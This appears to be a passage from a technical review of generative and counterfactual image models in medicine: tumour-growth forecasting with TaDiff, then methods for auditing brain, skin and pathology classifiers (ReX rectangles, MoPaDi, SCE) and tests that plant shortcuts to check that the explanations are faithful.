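Brain tumours pose a harder problem, because the scans usually come from ordinary care. Liu, Fuster-Garcia and colleagues (*Treatment-aware Diffusion Probabilistic Model for Longitudinal MRI Generation*, 2023) trained a diffusion model, TaDiff, on post-surgery scans of people with glioma, a tumour that spreads through the brain. TaDiff takes earlier scans, the treatment and a future date, and generates the later scan and an outline of the tumour. A user can enter a different treatment plan and compare the results.

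In ordinary care, doctors choose treatments partly by how dangerous a tumour looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fast tumours grow by 20 millilitres on standard treatment and 15 on intensive treatment, while slow tumours grow by 5 and 3. The intensive treatment is better for both. But if 80 patients with fast tumours and 20 with slow ones get the intensive treatment, while 20 with fast tumours and 80 with slow ones get the standard treatment, the average growth is 12.6 millilitres on intensive treatment and 8 on standard. A model that learned only from these averages would draw a larger tumour when the user chose the better treatment.

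The earlier scans that TaDiff uses should reduce this error, because they show how fast a tumour has been growing. They can't remove it if doctors choosing a treatment also considered things that the scans don't show, such as the patient's general health. Matching the real follow-up scan doesn't rule out the error either, because a model can accurately predict what happens to patients on the treatments their doctors chose and still be wrong about what would happen under other treatments.

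*3D-GlioPREDICT* (2026) points out two practical limits of TaDiff. TaDiff's description of the treatment does not include where in the brain the radiation goes, and the model needs several earlier scans, which a doctor planning a first course of radiotherapy won't have. *3D-GlioPREDICT* works from data available before treatment, which makes it more useful for planning. However, it lacks a record of how fast the tumour was growing, which would help to separate the effect of the treatment from the doctor's reasons for choosing it.

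Puglisi and colleagues suggest also using such models in drug trials, where simulations of patients' brains without the drug could replace some of the placebo group. Fewer people would go untreated, but any error in the forecast would bias the estimate of the drug's effect. If untreated patients lose 4% of the hippocampus a year but the model forecasts 3%, a drug that slows the loss to 3% would seem to do nothing. BrLP probably errs in this direction, since it seems to underestimate progression in Alzheimer's disease. A model that exaggerated ageing, as CounterSynth seems to, could make a useless drug look effective.

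## Brain tumours: the argument that an audit does not need plausible images

An image of how a patient's brain would look after treatment has to show a brain that the treatment could produce. Kelly and colleagues argue that images used to audit a classifier don't need to be plausible in this way. Their method alters a brain scan until a tumour classifier changes its answer, without using a generator or trying to draw a tumour.

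### One black box explaining another

When a generator draws a realistic tumour and the classifier's answer changes, the picture may reflect the classifier, the generator's training images or an accident of the search. Kelly and colleagues object that these influences are hard to separate, and that a very realistic image may hide the evidence the classifier used.

Some of the earlier cases support this argument. Pacemakers faded from Singla's altered X-rays although the classifier's score hardly depended on them, and much of what appeared in the Tübingen group's altered retinal images came from a second, robust classifier. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) raises a similar worry about using an outside encoder that does not match the classifier.

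A generator may also be unable to draw what the classifier uses. Zeng and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pacemakers in chest X-rays and rulers in skin photographs, so they knew what a correct edit should change. Their editor got the intended answer for 91.8% of the ruler images. For pacemakers, they tested only removal, because current diffusion models cannot draw such intricate devices realistically. An auditor using this editor could not show that adding a pacemaker raises a classifier's score for heart disease.

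Kelly and colleagues conclude that the most informative image is one close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class, whether or not the change resembles a disease.

### From a diseased image to a healthy one

The method starts with images that the classifier labels as diseased. For each one, a program called ReX looks for the smallest set of pixels that is enough to produce that label. It divides the image into four parts, blacks out different combinations of them and records which combinations of visible parts keep the label. It then divides those parts into smaller ones, and repeats the process from other random divisions. Pixels that often appear in the recorded combinations rank highest. ReX adds pixels in that order until the classifier gives the original label with everything else blacked out.

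The result is a sufficient explanation. A complete explanation must also be necessary, meaning that blacking out only its pixels changes the answer. Suppose a classifier answers "tumour" whenever it receives at least three of a slice's six bright pixels. Any three are sufficient but not necessary, because the classifier would still answer "tumour" from the other three. A complete explanation needs four, since blacking out four leaves only two.

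To alter an image that the classifier labels as healthy, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find the diseased image closest to it by Euclidean distance.
2. Take the pixels in that image's explanation and list their different brightness values.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the position of the explanation in the diseased one. A clinician can choose another position.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
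5. If the answer stays the same, take larger steps. If the image moves too far from the original, try a larger rectangle.
6. When the answer changes, smooth the rectangle's straight edges.

If no rectangle works, the method returns nothing. The search after ReX has no random steps, so the same scan always gives the same result.

Kelly and colleagues say that every change can be traced to evidence the classifier has used before, but this is true only of the brightness values. The list does not record how the pixels were arranged, so the altered image can show that the classifier responds to brighter tissue in a certain place, but not that it responds to a ragged outline.

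Plausibility also matters in the step that produces the list. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, warn that blacking out part of a tissue image creates something that isn't tissue, which distorts the explanation. ReX depends on blacking out, though the problem may be smaller for brain slices, which already have a black background, than for skin photographs.

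### The tests on brain slices and skin images

The researchers tested two existing classifiers. One detects low-grade gliomas in MRI slices from 110 patients, and the other separates malignant from benign lesions in a collection of 1,250 skin images. They altered every test image that the classifiers had labelled negative, rightly or wrongly, for a total of 560 brain slices and 277 skin images. The brain test set contained a fifth of the patients, so the 560 slices probably come from about 22 people, with some 25 slices each. Because neighbouring slices look alike, they provide much less evidence than images from 560 patients would.

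An altered image counted as a success if it changed the classifier's answer and stayed within a set distance of the original. The four distance measures included LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to two images and is 0 when the images are identical, and structural similarity, which is 1 when they are identical.

| Images | Success rate | LPIPS limit | Structural similarity |
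|---|---|---|---|
| Brain slices | 85% | 0.25 | at least 0.80 |
| Skin images | 67% | 0.48 | at least 0.79 |

These figures are for the version that uses complete explanations, which did best at small distances on both sets of images. But an LPIPS of 0.48 is not very close. In the chest X-ray tests by Xing and colleagues, a general image editor's output was about that far from the original after the editor made a change and reversed it, though distances for such different images are only roughly comparable.

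Kelly and colleagues compared their method with two generators that they trained on the same images. The first, GANterfactual, which Mertes and colleagues had tested on people without medical training, changed the classifier's answer for most brain slices. But the Euclidean distance between each altered slice and its original was greater than the distance between 99% of the pairs of images in the dataset. The altered images also closely resembled one another, which suggests that GANterfactual had learned a single transformation for every slice. The second, a diffusion model called MoPaDi, also changed the classifier's answers, but its brain images were much further from the originals than those of the new method, and some showed a completely different sample.

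On the skin images, both generators succeeded more often than the new method once the researchers allowed larger distances. So did the crude method of pasting the complete explanation of the nearest diseased image onto the healthy one. These three alternatives often succeeded by replacing the whole lesion.

The generators had little training data. MoPaDi's developers used 100,000 images for one of their models, while the entire skin collection has 1,250. They also train a new model for each dataset, whereas Kelly and colleagues kept the default settings. The comparison supports the argument that generators need too much data for many medical tasks, but not that a well-trained generator would mislead.

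The tests also leave out the most obvious comparison, an ordinary adversarial attack, which would probably beat the rectangles on both success rate and distance. Preferring the rectangles would then require another standard, such as whether a person can see and locate the change.

No clinician judged any of the images.

### What a changed answer can show

An image from this method shows that the classifier gives the altered scan a different label from the original. The implications for real scans are less clear, because a scanner will rarely produce an image of a healthy brain with a small brightened patch.

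Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, agree with part of Kelly's argument. They write that a low-quality image that clearly shows the features a classifier uses is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't. But they also require that the change could occur in practice and that the classifier responds strongly to it. Image classifiers have many small irregularities where a tiny change to the image happens to flip the label, and a search for the smallest change that flips it tends to find one of them. The patch may then show only that the classifier is fragile at that point.

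Moving the patch would help to settle this. If the same change alters the answer wherever it lies in the brain, the classifier is fragile. If it works only inside a tumour that the classifier has missed, the tumour probably has to be brighter for the classifier to detect it. Kelly's method allows this comparison because the user can choose the region, but the researchers do not report it. They also give one success rate for healthy slices and missed tumours together, although a changed answer means something different in each case. A clinician who knows that a slice contains a missed tumour could conclude from the changed answer that the classifier overlooks faint tumours, and check similar scans more carefully, but could not conclude this from a healthy slice.

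The disagreement is partly about what "faithful" means. For Kelly and colleagues, an explanation is faithful if only the classifier shaped it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) instead requires that the image be realistic, that similar realistic images get the same new answer, and that the change point in the direction in which the classifier's answer changes fastest. By this definition, an unrealistic patch cannot be faithful.

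*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* judges counterfactuals by their consistency with what the classifier has learned. This standard lies between the other two and is more useful. To estimate what the classifier has learned about the target class, the method repeatedly adjusts inputs to raise the classifier's score for that class, adding some randomness, and collects the results as a sample of what the classifier treats as typical. It uses no outside generator. A bright patch would pass if the classifier had learned that tumours are bright patches, but not if the patch had changed the answer only by luck.

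Innani and colleagues have separate terms for the two demands. *Causal validity* means that the highlighted feature influences the classifier, and *causability* means that the explanation helps an expert reach a clinically meaningful understanding. They note that an AI can have one without the other, and argue that clinical trust requires both. Kelly's patches have causal validity, at least for the altered scan, but their causability remains untested.

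### MoPaDi on tumour tissue

MoPaDi performed poorly on Kelly's brain scans, but its developers designed it for pathology, where doctors examine thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* reports tests on cancers of the bowel, liver, lung and breast.

An encoder compresses a small square of the slide, called a tile, into 512 numbers. A diffusion model learns to rebuild the tile from these numbers and a noise pattern that holds the remaining detail. To alter a tile, the computer keeps the noise pattern and shifts the 512 numbers, z, in the direction d that raises the classifier's score for the target class:

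new z = z + α · k · d

The constant k adjusts for the length of the list, and α sets the strength of the change. The diffusion model then generates the new tile.

The classifier also works from these 512 numbers rather than from the tile. MoPaDi therefore explains only classifiers built on its own encoder, not any classifier a hospital already has. Unless Kelly and colleagues adapted MoPaDi, the classifier that guided its brain images was different from the one they were auditing.

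In the lung cancer test, 98.8% of the altered tiles got the intended label at one of the stronger settings, and in the liver cancer test 100% did at the strongest. These rates partly reflect the developers' choice to raise α until most images changed class.

The most detailed test concerned microsatellite instability, a fault in DNA repair that occurs in some bowel cancers. The classifier was mediocre, with an area under the curve of 0.73, which fell to 0.67 on frozen tissue from another source. When the computer altered tiles to show the fault, the glands lost their orderly structure, and mucus and immune cells increased, all changes that pathologists already associate with microsatellite instability.

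Three board-certified pathologists checked 52 such sequences against a fixed list of features, whereas the dermatologists in the skin audit could describe whatever they noticed. The conditions made it easier to record a feature, since the pathologists knew which end of each sequence was the original, and a feature counted as present if just one of them ticked it.

In the stricter, blinded test, the same kind of panel plus a trainee classified 150 real and 150 altered tiles as real or synthetic. The readers mistook altered tiles for real ones in 41.7% of 600 judgements and recognised them in the other 58.3%. They were right about the real tiles even more often, so their overall accuracy was above 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The altered tiles were therefore convincing but still distinguishable from real ones. The set also contained the original of each altered tile, so a reader who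 noticed two nearly identical tiles could work out that one was fake.

### Four classifiers can agree for different reasons

MoPaDi's developers also trained three other classifiers for microsatellite instability, each using a different large pathology network as its encoder. As the alteration grew stronger, the predictions of all three moved towards the intended class. This is good evidence against an adversarial example, because a change that exploits one network's weights would be unlikely to shift the predictions of three others consistently. The altered tiles must contain something associated with microsatellite instability on real slides.

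That supports biological plausibility, but it is weak evidence that the alterations show what the audited classifier uses. Suppose an alteration adds immune cells and slightly darkens the stain. The audited classifier adds 2 points for the darker stain and none for the immune cells, while the other three each add 1.5 points for the immune cells and 0.5 for the stain. All four scores rise by 2 points, and a pathologist recognises the immune cells as a known sign, even though they had no effect on the audited classifier's score.

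The test can even count against a faithful image. If the alteration had changed only the stain, the audited classifier's score would still rise by 2 points, but the other scores would rise by only 0.5. The agreement would be weaker, even though the image would show exactly what the audited classifier uses.

Agreement does not fully establish the biology either, because the three classifiers learned from the same bowel cancer slides as the original one and could have learned the same shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes networks that appeared to detect cancer but relied on the staining of a particular laboratory.

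Bender and colleagues get a better second opinion from a new network, which they train from different random weights to imitate the audited classifier's outputs. The copy should learn the classifier's shortcuts but not the quirks of its particular weights. In the example above, the copy would also give 2 points for the stain. If an altered image changes the original's answer but not the copy's, it is probably an adversarial example.

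MoPaDi's developers did check staining directly. For each pair of tiles, they made one hybrid with the original tissue and the new stain, and another with the new tissue and the original stain. If the new stain alone raises the score by 1, the new tissue alone by 7, and both together by 9, the extra point from combining them is split equally, giving 1.5 for the stain and 7.5 for the tissue.

In the real test, the alterations towards microsatellite instability raised the raw score by a median of 8.9. Tissue structure accounted for about 7.4 of this and stain for about 1.1. These scores come from the audited classifier itself and are the strongest evidence in the study that it responds to the altered tissue. Many altered tiles visibly changed colour, so a reader judging by the images alone could easily have overestimated how much the classifier relied on colour. The developers caution that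 their stain-swapping method does not perfectly separate stain from tissue.

### Planting a shortcut

The most direct test of faithfulness is to create a classifier with a known weakness and see whether the altered images reveal it. Bender and colleagues did this with tissue images from several hospitals. They trained a classifier on malignant samples from one hospital and benign samples from another, so it could tell them apart by the look of each hospital's slides instead of by the cancer.

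They then compared four methods, which all use a diffusion model to keep the images realistic. ACE is the filtered attack by Jeanneret and colleagues, and DiME is an earlier method from the same group. FastDiME comes from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023). SCE is Bender's own method, which follows the gradient of a smoother copy of the classifier and forces each new image to differ from the previous one.

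| Method | Answer changed | Change also works on an imitation | Shows the dominant feature | Errors removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 12.8 | 7.0% |
| DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 2.1 | −3.8% |
| FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 64.5 | 16.3% |
| SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 64.8 | 22.0% |

The fourth column compares how often the altered images change the feature that dominates the classifier's decisions with how often that feature actually dominates. A score of 100 means the two match. The last column comes from a simulated user with perfect knowledge, who uses the altered images to correct the classifier. DiME changed the classifier's answer most often but almost never showed the dominant feature, and retraining with its images made the classifier slightly worse. An explanation can therefore look realistic and change the answer but still miss the flaw, as Kelly and colleagues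 suspect.

The same study also contains evidence against them. In a simpler test with artificial pictures of squares, Bender and colleagues removed only the diffusion model from SCE. The share of altered images that changed the classifier's answer fell from 100% to 48.5%. Of those, the share that also worked on an imitation of the classifier fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. The share of errors removed by retraining fell from 93.4% to 32.8%. Here the generator made the explanations more faithful, because it kept the search away from adversarial changes. The result concerns a search over pixels, though, and Kelly's rectangles might have done better. SCE also has an advantage on the imitation test, since its own search uses an imitation of the classifier.

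Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, planted a flaw by arithmetic, which leaves no doubt about what the classifier uses. They added 0.3 times the output of a classifier for arched eyebrows to the output of a classifier for smiling. They then altered a photograph with latent shift, the method from the chest X-ray videos, and measured

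relative change = change in the eyebrow score ÷ change in the smile score

In their example, this was 0.01 for the original smile classifier, and the eyebrows did not change. For the doctored classifier, it was 0.97, and the eyebrows visibly changed. An auditor can also check whether classifiers for unrelated things respond, which would point to a shared feature and possibly a shortcut. This is a better use of agreement among classifiers than asking whether other classifiers for the same disease agree.

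*Attri-Net* (2024) tested a classifier that makes its predictions from its own counterfactual maps, so it needs no separate generator to explain them. The study stamped the text "CXR-ROOM1" only on chest X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart. The text was legible in the image that summarises what the classifier associates with that condition, and it also appeared faintly in the image for oedema. The two conditions often occur together, so the classifier had apparently learned to use the stamp for both. A hospital cannot apply this design to a classifier it already owns.

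Other tests can only check for a shortcut that the auditor already suspects. Xing and colleagues also tested the direction of the X-ray beam as a shortcut, at ten strengths of the planted link. The share of changed predictions rose from 11% with no link to 47% with the strongest, while the area under the curve on real X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. The measure follows the planted shortcut well, though some predictions change even without one. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* uses the same design with three strengths.

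*Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Kumar, Fathi and colleagues, 2023) uses the altered images to score how heavily a classifier relies on an artefact, and tests the score on medical images with simulated and real artefacts. The score depends on the quality of the generator, so the generator's errors, such as Singla's vanishing pacemakers, could be mistaken for faults in the classifier. An audit therefore needs a planted feature that the classifier does not use, like the red dot in the skin audit, as well as one that it does.

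Neither Kelly's method nor MoPaDi has been tested on a planted shortcut. If researchers stamped a white label on every slice with a tumour, ReX would probably mark the label's pixels as sufficient for the diagnosis, and Kelly's algorithm would brighten a rectangle in the same corner of a healthy slice. That would expose a classifier that responds to any white patch there. If the classifier relied on the label's letters, the rectangle might not change the diagnosis, because the algorithm copies brightness and not shape.

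MoPaDi encodes each tile as 512 numbers, which cannot hold every detail, so it might leave out a small label. Classifiers built on its encoder work only from those numbers and could not use the missing label either, so the altered image would be accurate in omitting it. With any other classifier, the label could influence the diagnosis without appearing in the altered image.
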